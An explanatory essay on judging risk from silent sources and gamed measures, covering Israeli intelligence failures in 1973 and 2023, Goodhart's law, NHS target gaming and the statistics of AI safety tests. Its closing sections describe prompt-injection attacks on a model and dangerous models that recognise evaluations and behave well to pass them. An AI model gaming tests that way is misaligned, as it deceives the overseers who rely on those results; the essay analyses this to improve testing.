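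Kipnis explains such a miss by saying that the Egyptians knew the Israelis were listening, so they used paper envelopes, delivered by hand at the last minute, to give the order to turn the exercise into an attack. Colonel Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, also doubts that the devices would have added anything. He says that they were never part of the warning mechanism and that Zeira had enough intelligence without them.

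On the other side, Uri Naaman, then a young lieutenant in Military Intelligence, says that the devices confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war once Zeira finally had them switched on. But he did so only hours before the attack, after the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had received a warning from its agent Ashraf Marwan. What the lines carried in those hours may be a poor guide to what they carried on Monday. Bar-Joseph grants that he can't say what the devices would have picked up. He relies on the opinion of people who knew the devices from experience.

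The devices would probably have helped less than Elazar assumed. Still, four more days of listening might have caught something, and Zeira's colleagues thought the risk of exposure was worth taking. It is more certain that the false belief that the devices were on did harm. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Bar-Joseph calls the confusion over their status the "missing link" between Israel's wealth of information and its delay in mobilising the reserves. Kipnis gives more weight to diplomacy and the coming elections, but also says that everyone relied too heavily on the devices. Without the devices, Elazar would have had the same reports of Egyptian preparations, and no supposed silence on Cairo's telephone lines to weigh against those reports.

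In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Adam Raz agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled his superiors, but argues that Dayan knew they were off. He claims that Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first and that Zeira was serving that policy. Raz argues largely from motive. If he is right, Dayan's question on Friday morning needs a different explanation, but the accounts of Elazar and Galili still stand because they described their own beliefs.

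### The phones that stayed visible in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, thousands of fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Some of Israel's intelligence sources were working that night, but one of those sources, which was monitoring for a different kind of attack, reassured the army as a result.

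*'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024) gives the fullest press account of that source. Southern Command, the part of the army that faces Gaza, had worked with other agencies on a set of indicators for a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force. They assumed that the fighters would first enter "approach tunnels" to get near the border fence unseen, and that their mobile phones would then vanish from the network. This was the key indicator.

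On the evening of 6 October the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Southern Command's intelligence officer, whom Ilnai calls Colonel A., checked the indicators and asked the Shin Bet and Unit 8200, the successor to Unit 848, about the phones. Both told him that the phones were still in range and the fighters were following their routine. At about 3 a.m. his commander, Major General Yaron Finkelman, heard that the Nukhba had not disappeared.

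Ilnai says the observation was accurate. The ordinary fighters were following their routine because nobody had told them about the attack. The order reached them at about four in the morning, during prayers at the mosques. They then crossed the border above ground, carrying phones.

The indicator could not detect an attack above ground. It could have detected an attack through the tunnels only after the fighters had their orders, which in this case would have left about two and a half hours of warning. At 3 a.m. the phones would have looked the same whichever route Hamas had chosen.

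If the officers had thought an attack above ground as likely as one through tunnels, the third row of the table would have applied, and visible phones would have left more than half of the original risk. But they had reasons to think an attack above ground much less likely. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), a report on the Shin Bet's inquiry, says that Israel overestimated the strength of its border barrier. The army's leaders were also preoccupied with tunnels. Israel National News reports that when the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, spoke to the division commander after the attack began, his first question was about a possible tunnel.

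Few other sources could have corrected the impression the phones gave. Ilnai quotes someone familiar with intelligence work in Southern Command as saying that 98 per cent of the reports reaching the command came from Unit 8200. The figure comes from one unnamed person and measures the number of reports, not their importance. The SIM card warning, for example, came from the Shin Bet.

Press accounts of the later inquiries describe a heavy dependence on electronic sources, though they do not repeat the figure. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army had stopped running agents in Gaza about a decade earlier, leaving only the Shin Bet to run them. Some intelligence officials told the paper that Hamas had since broken up most of the Shin Bet's network. Others said that the Shin Bet still had extensive sources and that nobody knew why those sources gave no warning.

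### What the later inquiries change

The army's inquiries, published in February 2025 after Ilnai wrote, are hard to reconcile with his account of the phones. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* says that Unit 8200 had concentrated for years on Hamas's senior leaders and, as a matter of policy, did not actively watch lower-ranking commanders or fighters. The inquiry found that Military Intelligence had no location data from fighters' phones even on the day of the attack, when thousands of phones and radios were operating inside Israel.

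Ynetnews' later report, *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, says that Unit 8200 had stopped monitoring Hamas's field operatives well before the war. Yet it also says that officers cited the Nukhba's normal routine to reassure one another that night. The Shin Bet, which monitored mobile networks, may have been following the phones, or the reassurance may have rested on a few phones out of thousands. If it rested only on Unit 8200's usual coverage, the Nukhba's activity seemed routine partly because nobody was monitoring it, and the second reason for silence applied as well as the fourth.

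Other equipment may have been off too. El Balad's *ليلة العمى* ("The Night of Blindness"), an Arabic summary of an investigation by the Israeli journalist Avi Issacharoff, says that at about 11:22 p.m. officers in Unit 8200 found that an important warning system, meant to give signs of a large Hamas operation, was not working. It stayed down until 5:30 a.m. This report is second-hand and needs confirmation, but if it is true, anyone reassured by the lack of signs that night needed to know about the fault. Ynetnews reports that only one drone routinely flew over Gaza, and that its operators first switched on the camera at 4 a.m.

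Hamas also kept much of its planning away from Israeli listeners. According to The Jerusalem Post, it left a misleading trail on the channels Israel monitored electronically and communicated its real preparations by older methods. Only a few people knew the exact timing. But Ynetnews reports that the army's inquiry found Hamas had briefed dozens of men on Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight, which is hard to reconcile with Ilnai's four o'clock order. One prisoner said he had time to phone his family to say goodbye. If so, there were communications to intercept, and the lack of listening explains more of the silence than Hamas's secrecy does.

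The army's findings also suggest that some Hamas operatives did go underground. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* lists operatives entering tunnels among the warning signs. Israeli officials have since cleared more details for publication. Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* reports that the signs concerned Muhammad Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, and other senior commanders. At about midnight the army learned that someone had activated Deif's underground command centre. It sent a drone, which could not confirm whether he was there. The expectation that Hamas would move into tunnels was therefore partly right, but the indicator that Colonel A. checked concerned the fighters, who were still above ground.

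In November 2025 a committee that reviewed the army's inquiries concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. Israel National News quotes its finding that the army had high-quality information beforehand, including Hamas's invasion plan. The army could still have had poor coverage on the night itself. But commanders who knew the plan well would have had much less reason to treat a quiet network as proof that nobody was carrying it out.

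The border was quiet as well. Hamas had organised violent Friday riots at the fence all summer, but there were none on Friday 6 October. One duty intelligence officer told the inquiry that he had nothing to put in his daily report. Ynetnews says that the calm reinforced complacency. A sudden stop in a regular activity can be a signal, but this one had an innocent explanation, since mediators had reached an understanding with Hamas a week earlier that ended the protests. Officers should have expected roughly the same calm with or without an attack, so it should have changed their estimate of the risk very little in either direction.

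### The SIM cards

Unlike the phones and the fence, the SIM cards gave a positive sign. Hamas had acquired Israeli cards so that its fighters could communicate, and broadcast live, from inside Israel. *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) explains that nobody could trace the cards while they stayed wrapped, but the Shin Bet could see them as soon as they were switched on. The Shin Bet's inquiry counted 45, which were switched on gradually between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack.

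Officers read them as a drill because the same thing had happened before without an attack. Ilnai mentions Passover 2022. The Insider's *Eyes open, minds shut* adds the autumn holidays of 2022 and Ramadan 2023, when the number of cards was about the same. (Ilnai says in his later article that the number in October 2023 was far larger, but the Shin Bet's own finding supports The Insider.)

Three false alarms prove little, because even if half of all such activations preceded an attack, three in a row without one would happen one time in eight. According to Ynetnews, however, officers noted that night that such activity occurred every few weeks. If so, the record was much longer and the inference from it was better.

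The earlier alarms may not have been false. The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas came close to launching a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, which the army learned only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. These dates closely match the three earlier activations, since Passover 2022 fell in April, that year's autumn holidays ran into October, and Ramadan 2023 ended in April. None of these accounts connects the activations to the near-invasions, and Hamas may simply have drilled around holidays. But if the cards came on because Hamas was preparing attacks that it then called off, the Shin Bet was dismissing its best indicator over occasions when it had been right, which is Shlaim's problem of the cancelled attack.

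On the night before the October 7 attack, officers weighed the SIM cards against Hamas's apparent routine. At 1 a.m. the Shin Bet reported "a sequence of concerning signs" that Hamas was preparing an attack, according to JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct 7*. The same report said that signs from the field suggested "routine and restraint". Weighing the routine against the SIM cards was reasonable only if the routine would have looked different before an attack. It would have looked the same before an above-ground attack by fighters who did not yet have their orders. For such an attack, the routine had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have changed the officers' concern about the SIM cards.

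At midnight, Finkelman and Colonel A. discussed three explanations for the cards, according to The Jerusalem Post's timeline: a drill, an undefined and not very serious offensive move, and a local attempt to cross the border with at most dozens of fighters. They did not discuss an invasion by thousands, so nobody asked whether the phones would have revealed one.

### Testing a source with a known event

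A direct way to test whether a source is working is to give it something to report and see whether the report arrives. The best-known example comes from the Pacific in spring 1942. *Always Listening* (Arena Magazine, 2026), by a former US Marine signals intelligence officer, recounts that American codebreakers knew from Japanese messages that an offensive was coming against a place the Japanese called "AF". Some analysts thought AF was Hawaii, and others suspected somewhere in the Aleutian Islands. The intelligence staff of Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, wanted to know whether it was Midway, a small island base.

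The Americans sent an unencrypted message saying that Midway's freshwater condenser had broken and the garrison was running short of water. Soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of fresh water. This showed that AF was Midway, and Nimitz's carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet there in June.

This was a test of meaning, but it also checked much of the source. For the reply to arrive, the Japanese had to hear the bait, believe it and report it by radio, and the Americans had to intercept and read the report. If any of those steps had failed, there would have been silence.

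The planners also stood to learn much more from a Japanese report about water at AF than from silence. Suppose that AF was equally likely to be Midway, Hawaii or the Aleutians, and that a report had a 50 per cent chance of turning up if AF was Midway and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. A report would then have a likelihood ratio of 50 and raise the probability of Midway from 33 to 96 per cent, while silence would lower it only to 20 per cent. Silence would therefore do little harm, provided that the planners did not take it as proof that AF was not Midway.

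Instead of planting an event, an organisation can sometimes use one that it already knows about from elsewhere and that the source should have picked up. A possible example comes from a meeting in Dayan's office on 5 October 1973, where everyone knew that the Soviet Union had hurriedly evacuated its experts and their families from Egypt and Syria the night before. The evacuation may have used Soviet channels, and "totally quiet" may have meant only that nobody on the Egyptian lines was talking about war. Still, it would have been worth asking Zeira whether the devices had picked up anything about the evacuation. If they had not, either they were off or those lines did not carry news of that importance, and in both cases their silence was weak evidence against an attack.

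Southern Command could have run a similar check on its phone indicator. When Nukhba fighters went into tunnels during their exercises, some of their phones should have disappeared from the records. Comparing those records with exercises known from other sources would have shown how many phones the agencies could see and how quickly anyone noticed when phones disappeared.

A single success is weak evidence that a source usually works. To be 95 per cent confident that a source catches at least nine events in ten, a tester needs to see it catch 29 in a row. After ten catches out of ten, the tester can be equally confident only that it catches at least about 74 per cent of events. Few intelligence services can arrange 29 realistic tests, so the catch rates they use in calculations like those above will often be guesses, and they should repeat the calculations with a pessimistic figure.

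Testing a source can also expose it. Zeira had reason to be cautious after the Egyptians found Israeli equipment, and in October 2023 commanders held back aircraft and avoided other visible moves partly so that Hamas would not realise that Israel could see its SIM cards. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources. If a source is considered too valuable to use in an emergency, it gives no protection then, and people who don't know about the restriction will still count it among their safeguards.

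A planted event mostly tests whether the source is working. The water message showed that the Japanese would radio a report about a garrison's water supply, but not that they would radio every attack order. Similarly, no number of tunnel exercises can show whether phones would reveal an attack above ground. To find that out, someone has to list the ways the danger could arrive and work out what the source would have reported by now in each case.

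## Checking whether those being measured can adapt to the measure

A list of possible dangers goes out of date once the people being watched learn what the source looks for. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's measured is what matters* that, according to historical data, a statistical check on deaths in doctors' practices would have identified him in 1988. But they think he would probably have escaped detection if the health service had been running the check at the time and he could have looked up its thresholds. Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he could have kept the number of deaths below the threshold.

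Suppose that one doctor in 10,000 is a murderer, and that the check flags 90 per cent of murderers and 1 per cent of innocent doctors. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 90. If murderers learn to keep their figures ordinary, the check flags them no more often than innocent doctors, and the ratio falls to 1. The check still flags about 100 doctors in 10,000, so someone counting the flags would not notice that it had stopped working.

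### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart saw something similar in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen measures seemed to have fared worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed his law that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

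Goodhart did not mean his law very seriously. In his account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. An oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation had also disturbed the economy in those years. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement. It drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it a stronger claim than his.

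The social scientist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore predicts that the activity being measured will get worse, whereas Goodhart's predicts only that the measure will stop working. One of Campbell's examples is a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and the children spent lesson time learning answers that were useless to them outside the test.

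### How a measure stops working

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and only one of them requires anyone to cheat.

The simplest problem is selection on noise. Every score reflects both the thing being measured and some error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose that ten intelligence sources each catch 70 per cent of dangers, that their errors are independent, and that an agency scores them over ten events. On average, the source with the best score will have caught about nine. If the agency then relies on that source above the others and expects it to keep catching nine in ten, it will catch only seven on average. The central banks may have made this mistake too, since they chose measures of money for their steady records.

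*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score. In a simple model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if enormous errors are more common than enormous merit, higher scores can go with worse results among the top scores.

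Breakdown at extremes is harder to anticipate. A measure may be accurate within the range where people tested it and fail beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Likewise, a source with a long record of detecting border raids may have no record on invasions. Discounting its reports by a fixed amount would not help, because analysts cannot infer its error on invasions from its error on raids.

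A third mechanism operates when the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. The students ask more questions but may learn less, because the questions take up lesson time. Similarly, if a developer trains an AI model until an alarming internal signal disappears, the danger could remain.

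Deliberate gaming requires someone whose aims differ from those of the people measuring. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Hitler's use of couriers in 1944 was gaming of a kind, and so is good behaviour by an AI model that recognises a test. Gamers can also exploit the other mechanisms, for instance by pushing a measure into a range where it no longer works. An engineer monitoring a volcano or a bridge can skip this check because neither has aims.

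When people could be gaming a measure, it helps to ask how hard it would be for them to produce a reassuring reading without reducing the danger. The German army could easily keep an attack order off the radio, but hiding the movement of a tank army was much harder, and Allied aircraft did photograph Tiger tanks on flatcars. An observation that is hard to fake can therefore deserve more weight than one with a better record, especially if the adversary has had time to learn about both.

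### The economics of monitoring

Economists study monitoring as a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, whose effort the principal cannot see. For example, a company might pay a plant manager according to whether the plant has accidents. Luck also affects accidents, so the company may wonder whether to use a second signal as well.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derives the condition under which imperfect information of this kind improves the contract. Economists call the result the informativeness principle. Let *a* be the manager's effort, *x* the accident record and *y* the second signal. The second signal is worthless only if the probability of seeing both splits into two parts:

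p(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

Once the company knows the accident record, the second signal is equally likely under careful and careless management. If it is ever more likely under one than the other, it deserves some weight, however noisy it is.

A signal can help in judging a manager even if the manager has no influence over it. If an accident happened on the day of an earthquake, the earthquake makes carelessness a less likely explanation. A contract that uses such information to separate luck from conduct can also cost the company less, because managers generally dislike risk and want higher pay if their income depends on luck.

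The principle assumes that the agent dislikes risk, that the principal commits in advance to a contract that can depend on both signals, and that the extra signal costs nothing. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that monitoring brings no gain if the agent is indifferent to risk, since he can then bear the consequences of the outcome himself. Holmstrom's proof also uses a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, which checks only whether the agent would gain from small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a revised condition that also allows for large changes. The principle does not measure how much a signal is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out that this makes it difficult to compare the benefit of a more precise signal with its cost.

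The principle is encouraging for someone worried about relying on one source, because almost any second source is worth something. But the manager in this story can only choose how hard he works. He cannot tamper with the second signal, and he has no other duties to neglect.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who has several tasks. A hypothetical safety inspector finds hazards in two ways, by working through a checklist and by looking for problems that aren't on it. The number she finds by each method is the square root of the hours she spends on it. On a fixed salary, she works 32 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends 16 on each method, as her employer asks. She finds four hazards by each, eight in all.

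Her employer can count only the checklist hazards and starts paying her a bonus for each one. She now spends all 36 of her working hours on the checklist and finds six hazards. The number of checklist hazards she finds has risen by half, but the total number of hazards she finds has fallen by a quarter. An employer who looked only at the checklist figures would think the bonus was a great success.

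This happens because how tired she gets depends only on her total hours. An hour on the checklist now pays more than an hour of searching, so she has no reason to search at all. She will do both tasks only if an extra hour on either brings her the same reward. If the employer could also count the unlisted hazards and paid equally for both kinds, she would divide her 36 hours evenly and find about 8.5 hazards, more than she did on a fixed salary.

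When nobody can measure the second task, a fixed wage may be best even if the measure of the first task is excellent and the agent responds strongly to bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. The result holds when the tasks compete for effort, the employer needs both, and the agent does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If working through the checklist also helped the inspector notice unlisted hazards, a bonus could improve both tasks. The model also leaves out fraud. It covers an inspector who neglects her searching, but not one who invents hazards.

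### Targets in the English health service

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began publishing star ratings for trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS). Each trust received a single score based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers whose trusts did badly risked public shame and dismissal.

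One target required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 it became a key target in the star ratings, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent.

The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, then looked at how the recorded times were distributed. In an accurate record, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer, with no spike at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike there, which strongly suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to fall within the limit. The commission found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times in this way.

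Trusts could also improve their percentages without changing a recorded time. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and the rules were unclear about when timing should start. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more patients in time. If so, response times really did improve in towns but got longer in rural areas.

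A peak just inside a limit can appear even when the records are accurate. Hospital emergency departments had a target of four hours for each patient's stay, and researchers found a peak in the number of stays at four hours, though it was much less pronounced than the peak in the ambulance times at eight minutes. Staff could have produced the four-hour peak honestly by hurrying patients who were about to reach the limit.

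Patients provided a separate measure of the same stays. Official figures for 2004–05 show that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. The survey therefore put the share who stayed four hours or more at 23 per cent, nearly six times the official 4 per cent.

The survey is also some of the best evidence that the targets worked. The share of patients reporting a stay of under four hours rose by eight percentage points in two years, from 69 per cent in 2002–03. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would have changed over that period. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied, even though more people were using the departments.

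In March 2003 English trusts, which had star ratings, reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In the countries without star ratings, the figures were 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. The National Audit Office found that nine English trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Another auditor made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. But if only about one trust in 14 was deliberately misreporting, that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between England and its neighbours.

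Bevan and Hood are more cautious, saying that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much was offset by worse performance elsewhere, because the government never audited the data systematically. A page from LSE, the university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the targets reduced waiting times. Universities publish such pages to advertise their research, but the patient survey and the comparison between countries make Timmins's view the more likely one.

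The losses were mostly in areas without targets, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate. Other hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have made those ambulances slower to reach other people.

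The ratings were a poor guide to whether a hospital was dangerous. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. A patient who chose a three-star hospital because it seemed safer was therefore relying on a rating unrelated to the quality of its critical care.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bevan and Hood propose keeping targets but making the monitoring less predictable, as with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are on. Random checks of records work well against routine falsification. If an auditor checks a random 5 per cent of records and can recognise a false one, a trust that has falsified 60 records has a 95 per cent chance of being caught. With ten false records the chance is 40 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent, so an organisation that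 conceals a single disastrous fact will usually go undetected.

Visits can reveal things that no record contains. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from staff. The main drawback is the time visits take. The inspectors must also want to find the problem, which is harder to arrange. Soviet officials who supervised factories had a stake in the same production figures as the factories, and they tolerated or even encouraged the gaming. Ministers who have promised shorter waits may also be reluctant to pay for an audit of waiting times.

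An organisation can also avoid tying rewards to some of its measures. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the voting figures, even though the voting had far more elaborate safeguards. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently very little had depended on the census. But a measure without consequences gives nobody a reason to improve, so waiting times would probably have fallen much less in a health service that relied only on such measures.

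Useful measures are also hard to keep free of consequences. Manheim describes a reading test for young children in British schools that researchers had found useful for identifying those at risk of falling behind. It soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. An unrewarded measure is probably most useful as a check on a rewarded one. If the rewarded figure improves year after year and the other does not change, someone should investigate how the rewarded figure is produced.

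Rotation means replacing a measure before people have learned to game it, as examiners do when they write new papers each year. Candidates still learn what kinds of question to expect. Rotation makes it hard to compare one year with the next, and a new measure has no record of misses and false alarms, so nobody knows how much weight to give it. Manheim suggests a variation in which the organisation decides how much each measure counts only after the work is done. People then can't tell which measure is worth gaming, but they get feedback later, may think the decision unfair, and have to trust whoever makes it.

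Manheim also recommends setting a standard to reach instead of rewarding every further improvement, since this reduces the pressure on the measure. That may be true for organisations well above or below the standard, but those close to a standard, such as the eight-minute limit, can face intense pressure.

Adding more measures is often a good remedy. If a school measures only reading and arithmetic, art and science effectively count for nothing, so even a crude measure of them gives the school some reason to keep teaching them. Several measures are also harder to game together when improving one makes another worse, as often happens with speed and quality. But each measure costs money to collect, and someone has to work out how people might game it. A long list can also leave people unsure what the organisation wants from them.

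If the same trick works on every measure, adding measures only creates more things to game. Manheim gives the example of a school whose pupils cheat in exams. Examining them in more subjects doesn't stop the cheating, and it takes up teaching time. The NHS already had about 50 targets, and much of the data came from the trusts that the targets were meant to judge. The trusts could have made the same "corrections" to any other figure they supplied. The patient survey exposed the gap in emergency waiting times because the answers came from patients rather than hospitals.

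## Working out what a safety test of an AI model shows

An AI developer can record every result of a safety test accurately and still learn very little about how dangerous the model is. Reassuring results are mostly null results, in which the test found no sign of danger, and a dangerous model may produce them too.

In a common kind of test, testers send a model several hundred prompts (written requests) for something harmful, such as help with a weapon, and count how often it complies. The developer publishes the figures in a system card, the report released with a new model describing its tests and results. In a clean test, the model never complies. Readers can use the number of prompts to calculate how reassuring that result should be, though it sounds reassuring whatever the number.

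### What a clean test is worth

Suppose that a model responds harmfully to a proportion p of prompts, and that each response is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n prompts without a harmful response is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5 per cent, which gives the rule of three:

no failures in n trials: 95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

AdvBench, a widely used public test set, contains 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean test. The same calculation gives the 29 catches in a row that a tester needs from an intelligence source.

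The bound takes no account of what the tester believed beforehand, so the tester also needs a likelihood ratio. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint on tests in which people attack a model to find its faults, works this out for pairs of harm rates, where one rate is twice the other. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent:

clean test at 0.1% = 0.999^520 = 0.594

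clean test at 0.05% = 0.9995^520 = 0.771

likelihood ratio = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77

Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a probability of 44 per cent. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds tenfold, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 9 per cent. Kaur's figures for rarer harms follow the same pattern:

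| Harm rate of the more dangerous model (the safer one has half) | Chance that the more dangerous model passes 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of a clean test of 520 | Prompts needed for a tenfold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

The result in the second row is weak partly because the two rates being compared are so close. If the alternative were a model that never caused harm, the ratio would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. For the rarer harms, the choice of alternative hardly matters. At 0.01 per cent, the ratio is still 0.95 even when the alternative is a model that never causes harm.

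A single harmful response can be evidence of either safety or danger. If a model's rate of harmful responses is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, one harmful response to 520 prompts favours the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, because testers would expect about five at the higher rate. But if testers can reproduce that response, they have also shown that the model is capable of it, which no number of harmless responses could have ruled out.

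### Rare and severe harms

The harms that worry developers most may be very rare, and nobody has measured how rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 10,000 requests for it. It would give 100 harmful answers to a million such requests, yet it would pass the 520-prompt test 95 per cent of the time.

Severity also raises the standard the test has to meet. Kaur derives this standard from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start even, a developer should release the model only after evidence with a ratio of 0.01 or less. A clean test reaches that ratio after 915 prompts if the harm rate in question is 1 per cent, but needs 92,097 if the rate is 0.01 per cent. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

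Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 prompts and concludes that, for harms below a certain rate, developers should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence. A large developer could probably exceed that limit, because computers can send prompts cheaply. But writing 100,000 prompts that differ in more than wording is much harder, and only those prompts would count as fully separate tests.

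Better attackers help more than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, that failure is 0.11 times as likely for a dangerous model as for an acceptable one (0.1 divided by 0.9). An ordinary test for a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to match that. But if the team also broke 85 per cent of acceptable models, the ratio would be 0.67, so a high success rate does not prove that a test is good.

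A developer can learn the first of these rates by setting the team to work on a model known to have the dangerous capability. This is the same idea as the false message about Midway's water supply, which gave the codebreakers something to find. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers found the capability.

### Prompts that are not independent

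The arithmetic so far treats every prompt as a fresh trial. In practice, people write a few dozen templates and then vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 2 per cent, although the substitution is only approximate.

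Attack tests show the same clustering. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) includes results from an automated attacker, built by the firm Gray Swan, that hid instructions in material the model read while working, a technique called prompt injection. In coding tasks without extra safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acted, single attempts succeeded 7 per cent of the time. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 57.5 per cent of them. If every attempt had had an independent 7 per cent chance, it would have succeeded in practically all of them. Some scenarios were evidently far harder than others, so counting 200 failures in one hard scenario as 200 independent trials would badly overstate the evidence.

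Those figures also show that the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the risk from a determined adversary, who will keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

A clean test also applies only to the kind of prompt it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set with 9,089 real queries from ordinary use, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This matters less than it may seem, because prompts written for an attack test should look different from ordinary questions. It is still unclear whether they look like the prompts that real attackers write, and Kaur knows of no large public collection that could settle the question.

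### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behaviour. If a dangerous model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the tester is falsely reassured, as Israel's chief of staff was in 1973 when he received no warning from listening devices that he didn't know were switched off.

In an invented example, a dangerous model misbehaves on 1 per cent of prompts and a safe one never does. A clean test of 458 prompts then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well throughout:

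clean test if the model is dangerous = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

If the odds of danger were even before the test, the probability of danger after a clean result is now about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Adding prompts does not fix this, because the ratio can never fall below 0.10. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the test, the probability of danger stays above 33 per cent however long the test is.

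If a model recognises that it is being tested but behaves exactly as it would have otherwise, the test provides the same evidence as if the model hadn't noticed. Testers therefore need to know both how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

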